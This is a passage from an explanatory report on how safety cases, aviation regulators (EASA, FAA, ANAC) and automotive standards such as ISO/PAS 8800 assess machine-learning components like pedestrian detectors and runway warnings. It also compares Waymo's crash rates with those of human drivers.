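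### Putting the argument on paper

Engineers need to show an assessor how these defences add up, and a safety case is the usual way to do so. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is the material that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. For the detector and monitor in the worked example, a very short case might be:

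- Claim: within its operational domain, the car fails to respond to a person in its path no more than once in 10 million hours.
- Argument: this happens only if the detector fails and the monitor misses the failure. The detector fails at most once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000, and nothing causes both to fail together.
- Evidence: road tests of the detector, tests of the monitor with artificial failures, and an analysis of shared sensors, power supplies and training data.

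An assessor can see at once that the figure depends on there being no shared causes of failure, the claim with the weakest evidence. A real safety case splits each part of the argument into smaller claims and can be hundreds of pages long.

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases assume a stable design, but a language model's supplier may change the model without notice. A detector with frozen weights is more stable, but its makers still have to revise the safety case each time they retrain it.

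AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, guides developers through the part of the case that concerns the network. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, summarise its six stages while adapting it to systems that learn by trial and error. For the person detector, they would work roughly like this:

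1. Safety scoping: the developers describe the car, its operating conditions and the network's role. They take over the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have assigned to the network, such as reporting a person early enough for the car to stop from 50 km/h.
2. Safety requirements: they translate these into terms that machine-learning engineers can use, such as the share of people within 40 metres that the network must find in five frames.
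3. Data management: they set requirements for the images and justify them under four headings. The images must be relevant (taken with the camera model used in the car), accurate (correctly labelled), balanced (with enough children and wheelchair users) and complete (covering the whole operational domain).
4. Model learning: they train the network, record their design choices and run their own tests.
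5. Model verification: an independent team checks the finished network against the safety requirements.
6. Model deployment: they install the network in the car, test it in realistic scenarios and log its erroneous behaviour.

At each stage, developers fill in a template with their evidence to produce one part of the overall argument. If verification fails, they may have to go back and collect more images. AMLAS does not provide numerical targets, so in stage 2 developers have to justify the required detection rate from the design of the whole car. It also assumes that the stage 1 requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.

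*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and presents the complete safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and has a deliberately tiny operational domain, so the case is mainly useful as a worked example for other developers.

### UL 4600 and the overarching properties

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum test distance. Developers choose their own methods, but their case has to address long lists of hazards, pitfalls and other topics. A company can't leave out awkward subjects such as maintenance mistakes or people who misuse the vehicle. An independent assessor checks the case.

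Developers must also define safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. Suppose one claim is that the detector loses track of a nearby pedestrian no more than once in 1,000 hours. If a fleet records 50 such losses in its first 1,000 hours, the claim is almost certainly false, and the company can act before anyone is hurt. Regulators have also started to rely on safety cases, including in a new UN regulation for automated cars.

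The FAA and NASA are considering three "overarching properties" as the basis for an alternative means of compliance for aviation software that existing standards don't fit. A product must have all three. Intent means that its defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from it. Correctness means that it behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

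Paul and colleagues had already applied these properties to a network whose failure would have only minor effects. In July 2026 they published arguments for the runway network, which they treat as DAL A. Innocuity was the hardest to adapt, because reviewers can't trace the parts of a neural network back to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to list the network component's failure conditions and show that a requirement addresses each one, either in that component or later in the system, as with the flight computer's announcement. They also keep development data separate from the data used to qualify the finished network.

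The argument works only if the list of failure conditions is complete, and Paul and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove for real-world systems. They also don't prescribe how developers should show that the network satisfies each premise. The properties therefore give an applicant a clear outline for a discussion with the FAA, but the applicant still needs convincing evidence. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

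### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence that doesn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases for this reason. She would rather engineers look for ways a system could become unsafe.

The best-known example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had missed serious dangers, partly because of a widespread assumption that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

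*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter safety cases. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if the statements supporting it are true. "The detector found every wheelchair user in the tests, so it will find them on the road" fails this standard. The developers would have to add a claim that the test images adequately represent the wheelchair users the car will meet, and support it with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they resolved each one.

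Supporters can also reply that checklists are open to the same bias, since the engineers who fill them in want the product to pass too. A checklist may also contain less of the reasoning that a critic needs. UL 4600's prompts make it harder to leave things out, and its performance indicators can expose a false claim even if everyone who wrote the case believed it.

These answers are reasonable, but they depend on who does the checking. A deductive argument from a false assumption is still wrong, and the people who made the assumption are often the least likely to question it. An independent reviewer with the time and authority to challenge the case has a better chance of finding the error. In the worked example, such a reviewer would probably start with the claim that nothing can defeat both the detector and the monitor.

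## How are aviation regulators admitting machine learning?

Aviation regulators have begun to allow neural networks on aircraft, so far mainly small ones that advise pilots. The two most influential regulators took opposite approaches. EASA, the European regulator, wrote general guidance before approving any application. The FAA asked companies to propose applications and worked out with them, case by case, what evidence they would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first".

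### How much authority the AI has

EASA sorts AI applications into three levels by how they divide decisions between the system and people. Suppose an airline fits a version of the person detector to its aeroplanes to watch for ground staff during taxiing. The sublevels in this table come from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposed rules, and the examples are illustrative.

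| Level | Role of the AI | What the taxiing system might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assists people | Outlines ground staff on a cockpit display |
| 1B | Helps people make decisions | Advises the pilots to stop |
| 2A | Cooperates with people | Brakes by itself while the pilots supervise |
| 2B | Collaborates with people | Agrees a new route with the pilots when someone blocks the taxiway |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | Taxis alone, with a remote operator who can step in |
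| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | Taxis alone, and nobody can step in |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which still depends on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 display can be critical if pilots rely on it in fog, while a Level 3 system might steer a small drone over empty fields, where a crash would hurt nobody. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) cautions that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself, because pilots also need training, usable alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover.

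### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left arm from the requirements for the whole system to detailed requirements and code. Then they work up the right arm, testing the code, the components and finally the whole system against the requirements they wrote on the way down.

Training a model has no place in this diagram. EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss developer of vision systems, therefore proposed a W-shaped process in an early joint study, which EASA calls its first major step towards defining learning assurance. In outline, developers go down and up twice:

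1. Down: they take over the requirements that the system's designers have assigned to the learned component. They collect data, divide it into sets for training, validation and testing, and train the model.
2. Up: they verify the trained model against its requirements, still on the development computer.
3. Down: they convert the model for the aircraft's computer and implement it under the existing standards for software and hardware.
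4. Up: they check that the converted model performs as the trained one did, then test it as part of the whole system.

The repetition is necessary because the model that passes the tests in step 2 differs slightly from the one that will run on the aircraft. Suppose the detector gives a crouching mechanic a score of 0.604 on the development computer. On the aircraft's smaller computer, which stores the weights with fewer digits, the score might be 0.597. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would detect the mechanic in the laboratory but miss him on the taxiway. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must integrate the model before they can verify that the two versions match, because they cannot do so by examining software and hardware items separately.

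### What learning assurance requires

Learning assurance is the machine-learning counterpart of development assurance. EASA defines it as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must also perform as required, generalise to new data and be robust. EASA's second concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, turns this definition into numbered objectives, including these:

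| Objective | What developers have to do | Example for the taxiing system |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data and verify that the data meets them | Check that the images include staff in rain gear and that the labels are correct |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures and validate the model on independent data | Set a maximum miss rate and measure it at airports that supplied no training images |
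| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if they rely on it for certification | Record the computers and software libraries |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Calculate how far the miss rate on new images could exceed the measured one |
| LM-06 | Document each conversion of the model and show that it does no harm | Compare scores before and after rounding the weights |

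An assessor can check most of these much as they would for ordinary software, by looking for records and test results. LM-04 is harder to check because generalisation bounds have the weaknesses described earlier. EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project partly to find practical ways to meet this objective.

EASA also wants two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough information to find out why a model behaved as it did, so the system has to record data in service. Pilots need information in time to act on it. When an aeroplane is taxiing, that might be a box on the display showing where a person is. EASA accepts that it may be impossible to fully understand a model's logic, and in that case expects additional safety measures.

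### Which functions EASA excludes for now

EASA will not initially accept learned components that contain items at DAL A or B, the two highest assurance levels. It also requires supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), completed before the system enters service. Applicants can't claim a lower assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this caution to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods.

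The amount of testing required gives some reason for drawing the line below DAL B. A test fleet might manage the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the rate allowed for a major failure condition, which normally leads to DAL C. For a hazardous condition, which normally leads to DAL B, it would need 30 million hours. Assurance levels are not failure rates, but the lack of direct evidence is much more serious at DAL B than at DAL C.

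The taxiing system might qualify at DAL C if it only outlines people for pilots who are also looking out of the window. If it replaces the pilots' lookout and brakes by itself, the safety assessment would probably put it at DAL B or higher, above the limit, because a missed detection could kill someone. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, has already demonstrated automatic taxiing with an aircraft that stopped for an unexpected object without pilot input.

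The ban on learning in service still allows updates. EASA expects developers to retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Even if they change only the computer that runs the model, they have to work out which objectives the change affects. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby would like a way to update models periodically without full recertification, but thinks regulators and industry have yet to define one.

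### European guidance without finished rules

The 2024 concept paper is 283 pages long, but EASA says the objectives in it are neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The objectives gain force through individual projects. For example, when an applicant proposed to embed a deep-learning network in a product, EASA wrote a special condition, an extra set of requirements for technology that the ordinary rules don't cover. The condition directs applicants to EASA's guidance for Level 1.

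EASA began turning this guidance into general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for AI at Levels 1 and 2, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave the consultation period as three months, but comments closed in March 2026.

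*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. A second proposal, to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation, was still to come. That is a large job, because EASA's terms of reference for the task list regulations on pilots' licences, air traffic controllers, drone airspace, aerodromes and ground equipment, among others, along with all the related certification specifications. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place this work in a phase from 2024 to 2027.

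Meanwhile, EASA is extending its guidance to more advanced systems. On 3 June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge), reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and Level 3. If Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, is right, few of these systems will need approval soon. He told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

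EASA is therefore exploring Level 3 systems decades before some of them are likely to fly, while companies with Level 1 products still depend on special conditions. This early work helps developers of long-lived aircraft see what the regulator will probably want, but EASA has had to write much of its guidance with little experience of real certification projects.

### What the FAA asks of a trained model

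The FAA used a series of technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 to prepare a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which it published in 2024. The roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to keep its existing processes wherever they work and to begin with narrow, less critical functions. Drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights can provide early experience at lower risk.

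Another principle separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA will begin with frozen models, as EASA does. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers and developers remain accountable for what the AI does.

When a project raises a problem that existing methods don't cover, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record the problem and agree on a means of compliance. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should address. The table uses invented figures to apply them to a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

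| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the development data | An average difference of 100 feet |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Its response to an impossible aircraft weight |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | An average of 150 feet on new flights |
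| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | 95% confidence that the error is below 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A shift of 200 feet for a 1% change in weight |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data covers the valid inputs | Data for all permitted weights, temperatures and winds |

Applicants are to write requirements based on these characteristics and then supply evidence that the installed system meets them. This is fairly straightforward for a model with a few numerical inputs. With five inputs and 20 chosen values for each, there are 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can easily run. But an image of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible versions, which is too many to test. "Data completeness" for a person detector therefore has to mean a representative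 sample, and developers have to argue about what counts as representative.

### Why Collins chose a cruise-level adviser

The small Collins Aerospace network described earlier, which recommends cruising altitudes, gave the FAA an early case to work on. Collins calls the function Recommended Cruise Level, and it is at DAL D.

Collins first wrote a white paper for the FAA describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, the origin and preparation of the training data, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then agreed to a means of compliance and documented it in an issue paper that applies to several of its technical standard orders (minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment). The network had to meet the same assurance level as equivalent conventional software.

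Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said the company worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. The function offered pilots no new capability, and Ford said "the goal was to test the certification path itself". A modest function suited that purpose because Collins and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence with little risk to passengers if they overlooked something.

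The project showed that a company and the FAA can agree on evidence for a neural network within the existing rules, but it avoided most of the difficulties with those rules. At DAL D, Collins did not need a meaningful measure of structural coverage or a way to trace requirements to individual weights, and it could check the network against the old algorithm.

Such an agreement also helps the rest of the industry less than a published standard would. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed issue papers for common uses of AI, so that other applicants know what to expect.

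### A runway warning reaches airliners

In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft and the approval of an Embraer system that warns pilots when an aeroplane may be unable to stop before the end of the runway. ANAC classes the system as Level 1 because it only gives warnings and cannot move the controls. Embraer used frozen multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, because they calculate quickly and need little memory.

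During the final approach, the system repeatedly compares the distance needed to stop with the runway available. Its inputs include speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). If the margin is too small, the crew can abandon the landing or brake differently after touchdown.

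EASA very probably approved a learned function in July 2026, when it approved Embraer's runway warning system for the E-Jet E2 family of airliners. Reports of the European approval mention only algorithms, and the Brazilian announcement does not name the aircraft model, but the manufacturer and function are the same and EASA's approval followed Brazil's. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) had also named runway warnings as a likely first application. The approval came somewhat later than EASA had planned. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that its framework would allow a Level 1 certification in 2025.

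Embraer's system and the Collins adviser both use small, frozen networks to make calculations from numerical inputs, and both leave the decision to the pilots. The runway warning matters more to safety because a missing alert could contribute to an accident, but engineers can still work out from physics whether an aeroplane should be able to stop.

Daedalean's system for spotting other aircraft would be a stronger precedent for camera-based detection. It is intended for DAL C, and by June 2025 EASA and the FAA had jointly completed two of four audits, according to the trade magazine AIN (2025). Daedalean then expected certification by the end of that year. Its chief executive told the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA that the system would probably be the first safety-critical machine-learning product in civil aviation, but Embraer seems to have been first. Destinus, a company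 with defence products, has since bought Daedalean and, according to Aerospace Testing International, plans to continue the civil work and also use Daedalean's technology in interceptors and cruise missiles.

### A standard for both sides of the Atlantic

DO-178C is a common standard because the FAA and EASA both accept it as a means of compliance. SAE International and EUROCAE want to provide an equivalent for machine learning, under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). Their joint working group, formed in 2019, first published the gap analysis discussed earlier, then a taxonomy in December 2024.

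The draft standard adds a layer for machine learning between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Developers would follow a W-shaped process for the learned component and keep using DO-178C for the code that runs it. They would also analyze, as usual, what happens if the function fails, and could not use the standard if the result called for more than DAL C.

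According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE working group, the first issue of the standard covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and leaves out information security and human factors. The group could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A and B. Even with these limits, an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The group planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June.

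The group has since moved its target for publishing the standard to 31 December 2026. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft and the next meeting as 7 December. The companion report with worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to the end of June 2027. Studies of reinforcement learning are also due then, and the group plans to cover more techniques in a second issue.

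EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time for the European rules. To recognise the standard, EASA also requires it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, deal with learned components from beginning to end, and reflect experience from many kinds of projects. These conditions make the standard more useful to EASA, but they give the working group more to agree on before it can publish.

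### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers produce a model instead of how well the finished model works. Two companies could follow the same careful process and end up with person detectors of different quality, one missing 1% of people and the other 5%. Judging conventional software by its development process has a similar weakness, but reviewers can at least read the code. The six characteristics are the FAA's attempt to get evidence about the finished model.

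The working group replies, in effect, that its standard does depend on performance. Its slides describe requirements that set performance thresholds at system level, and they treat a deployed model like other software, which either meets its requirements or does not. The two sides therefore disagree partly about emphasis, and the right balance between evidence about the model and evidence about the process probably depends on the assurance level. At DAL C and D, developers can gather a good deal of direct evidence about a model, so the FAA has good reason to ask for it. At DAL A, they would need billions of hours of testing, so they would have to rely more on evidence about the process. Because the first issue of the standard goes no higher than DAL C, the FAA's objection is strong at the levels where the standard would apply.

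### Paying for certification twice

Manufacturers worry that they will have to satisfy EASA and the FAA in different ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that duplicate certification would raise costs so much that companies would probably give up on machine learning and its safety benefits. They have a commercial interest in avoiding the expense, but the concern is plausible, particularly for small suppliers. One set of tests might provide both EASA's generalisation bound and the FAA's expected error, but the company would still have to present the results in two different arguments and answer two sets of questions.

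The two agencies could reduce this work without waiting for ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that they accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU aviation safety agreement and run joint pilot projects. In Daedalean's audits, for example, both agencies sent delegations to examine the same product. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agencies also announced regular leadership reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation. Until the agencies agree on more, manufacturers have to build components that meet the stricter requirement on each point.

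### Pilots and "black boxes"

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. This position conflicts with EASA's Level 2, which allows a system to act under supervision.

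The association also wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. EASA agrees, if this means that the results must be equally safe. But even Embraer's small neural networks might not qualify if it means that engineers must be able to trace every part of the program to a requirement.

EASA's requirement for explanations that pilots can use is a partial safeguard. A runway warning can include the speed and remaining distance, which the crew can compare with what they see. On a taxiway, if the display draws a box around a mechanic, pilots can check it by looking out of the window. But if the network misses the mechanic, the display shows an empty taxiway, and pilots have no prompt to check it.

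## How did automated cars reach the road before standards for their AI?

A carmaker in the United States certifies for itself that a new model meets the federal safety rules, and can then sell it without government approval. By contrast, an authority must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it. The federal rules for cars contain very little about how software should drive, so companies could put learned driving software on public roads without waiting for a standard.

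### Checking cars before or after the sale

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brakes, lights and airbags. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking, with track tests that use pedestrian dummies, but no federal regulation covers systems that do all the driving. NHTSA oversees those systems mostly after the cars are in use, when it collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. A recall of a driverless car is often a wireless software update.

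American states decide who may operate driverless cars. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that had received a permit for driverless testing. The state has since updated its rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists stricter readiness criteria for permits, standards for remote staff and broader reporting duties.

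The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which an authority examines and tests a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell vehicles of that type. If no regulation covers a system, a European manufacturer usually needs an exemption to sell it, whereas an American company can generally sell it unless a rule forbids it.

### Broken parts, weak designs and poor data

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers harm from malfunctions, such as a loose camera connector or a bug in the braking code. But a car can also hit someone when every part works as designed, for example if low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, and the standard doesn't cover such cases.

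ISO published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), in 2022 to cover such cases. Under the standard, the camera's weakness against the sun is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition that makes it hazardous. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They can deal with a known hazardous scenario by adding a radar or narrowing the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous ones by testing and driving, then argue that few enough remain.

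Neither standard explains how to collect training images or when a network has learned enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI. It provides a model for tracing AI errors to their causes, a method for deriving safety requirements from those causes, and a life cycle from data collection to monitoring after sale. It also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller built with machine learning.

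| Why the car misses a pedestrian | Main document |
|---|---|
| A connector comes loose and the camera sends black images | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun hides the person from a working camera | ISO 21448 |
| The training images contained too few wheelchair users | ISO/PAS 8800, building on ISO 21448 |

A fourth document, ISO/TS 5083, covers automated driving systems as a whole. One of its annexes applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

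### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to evidence

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the specification for a camera-based network that recognises British road signs. This is easier than detecting people, because the law defines what a stop sign looks like.

The vehicle's engineers begin with ISO 26262 and decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car passes in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. For instance, if the car may miss one sign in 1,000 miles and passes 500, it may miss one in 500.

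The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches. The engineers consider how many detections the decision software needs and how far the car takes to stop comfortably, and arrive at three requirements:

- The network detects a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of one.
- It does not report a stop sign with more than 99% probability where there is none.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

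At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking ten images a second would have 60 chances to detect the sign. But misses can cluster on particular signs, as they could with the no-entry signs on taxiways. A network could average 95% by detecting 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detecting the twentieth.

The developers then translate the three requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use, mean average precision. This is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of signs found, the share of reports that are right and how well the boxes fit. They measure fit by dividing the area of overlap between the network's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the network's box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 1,200 pixels and the total area is 2,000, so the fit is 0.6.

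Hawkins sets the minimum score at 0.90. The developers must justify that figure by showing that a network scoring at least 0.90 also meets the original requirements in metres and frames. A combined score makes this harder because well-placed boxes can partly make up for missed signs.

The network also has to reach 0.90 in varied conditions. Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. The data should represent every combination that can occur. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of about 1,200 per kind. Even if each image of a sign showed a different combination, 1,200 images could not cover them all.

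The developers filled gaps such as heavy rain with synthetic images. They used generative AI for rain and glare and simpler mathematical models for fog, and checked random samples. Because the photographs came from Germany, they also removed signs that don't exist in Britain. They argued that the camera was similar enough to the one on the target vehicle, grouped rare wildlife warnings into one class, and discarded surplus speed-limit signs.

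The development team started training with a network from an automated truck, produced many candidate versions and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. People outside the team then assembled a separate set of test images, including hard combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network's score stayed at 0.90 or above until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale.

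The haze result is useful evidence only if someone can say how thick a real fog corresponds to 0.5. If the operational domain includes thicker fog, the developers have to improve the network or ask the vehicle's designers to exclude such weather. After resolving problems like this, they use the requirements, data checks, training log and test results to argue that the component is safe.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

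The developers in the example chose the 95%, the 80 metres and the score of 0.90 themselves, and none of these figures comes from ISO/PAS 8800. A competitor could choose a score of 0.80 and try to justify it. The specification requires pass/fail criteria for every test case for an AI component, but the manufacturer writes them. ISO explains that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because there are so many applications and the technology is changing so quickly.

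The specification also excludes hazard and risk analysis, so the tolerable number of missed pedestrians has to come from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or the manufacturer's own work. According to the ISO catalogue, the specification gives no specific guidance on AI-based software tools and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

ISO is slowly developing more guidance. In June 2026 it began work on two Technical Reports, which can't contain requirements. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes one, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) describes the other. ISO is also preparing a full international standard. The part on definitions and concepts, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), entered the work programme on 7 October 2026.

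### The services came first

| Year | Driverless cars | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo | ISO 26262, first edition |
| 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian | ISO 26262, second edition |
| 2020 | Waymo opens its driverless service in Phoenix to the public | UL 4600, on safety cases |
| 2022 | Waymo expands to San Francisco | ISO 21448 |
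| 2023 | Waymo expands to Los Angeles, and Cruise loses its driverless permits | |
| 2024 | Waymo begins limited service in Austin | ISO/PAS 8800, in December |
| 2025 | Waymo offers the public freeway rides | ISO/TS 5083 |
| 2026 | Waymo reaches 15 metropolitan areas, and California bars it from freeways | UN regulations, in June |

By the time ISO published its first specification for AI in road vehicles, Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver. The company had the older standards and its own safety case to guide it, but no outside document specified what evidence would show that a neural network was safe.

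### Two crashes that closed programmes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who could have braked, had been looking at a phone. Nothing had broken, so this was largely the kind of harm that ISO 21448 would later address.

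Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had its worst accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

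Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes, although the crashes may not represent how such vehicles usually perform. To find out, researchers need to know how far the vehicles drive.

### How often driverless cars crash

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had far fewer crashes than it estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

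| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles in police crash records from the same cities and the same types of road. It weights the figures for human drivers towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

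For a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Teoh and colleagues took the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors. Only 22% of the crashes met this test. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles.

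Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% lower, according to Smart Cities Dive. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, and the authors say the method can't keep up with growing fleets. But an independent group using a different method also found a large reduction, which makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's figures as a product of its own choices.

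Both comparisons leave out freeways, where mistakes happen at higher speeds. They also use average human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if the software stays unchanged and there are no deaths.

Nothing comparable exists for Tesla, whose robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. Regulators have dealt with its driver-assistance systems for longer. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating 2.4 million Teslas, which rely mainly on cameras,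 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

### Faults that crash rates miss

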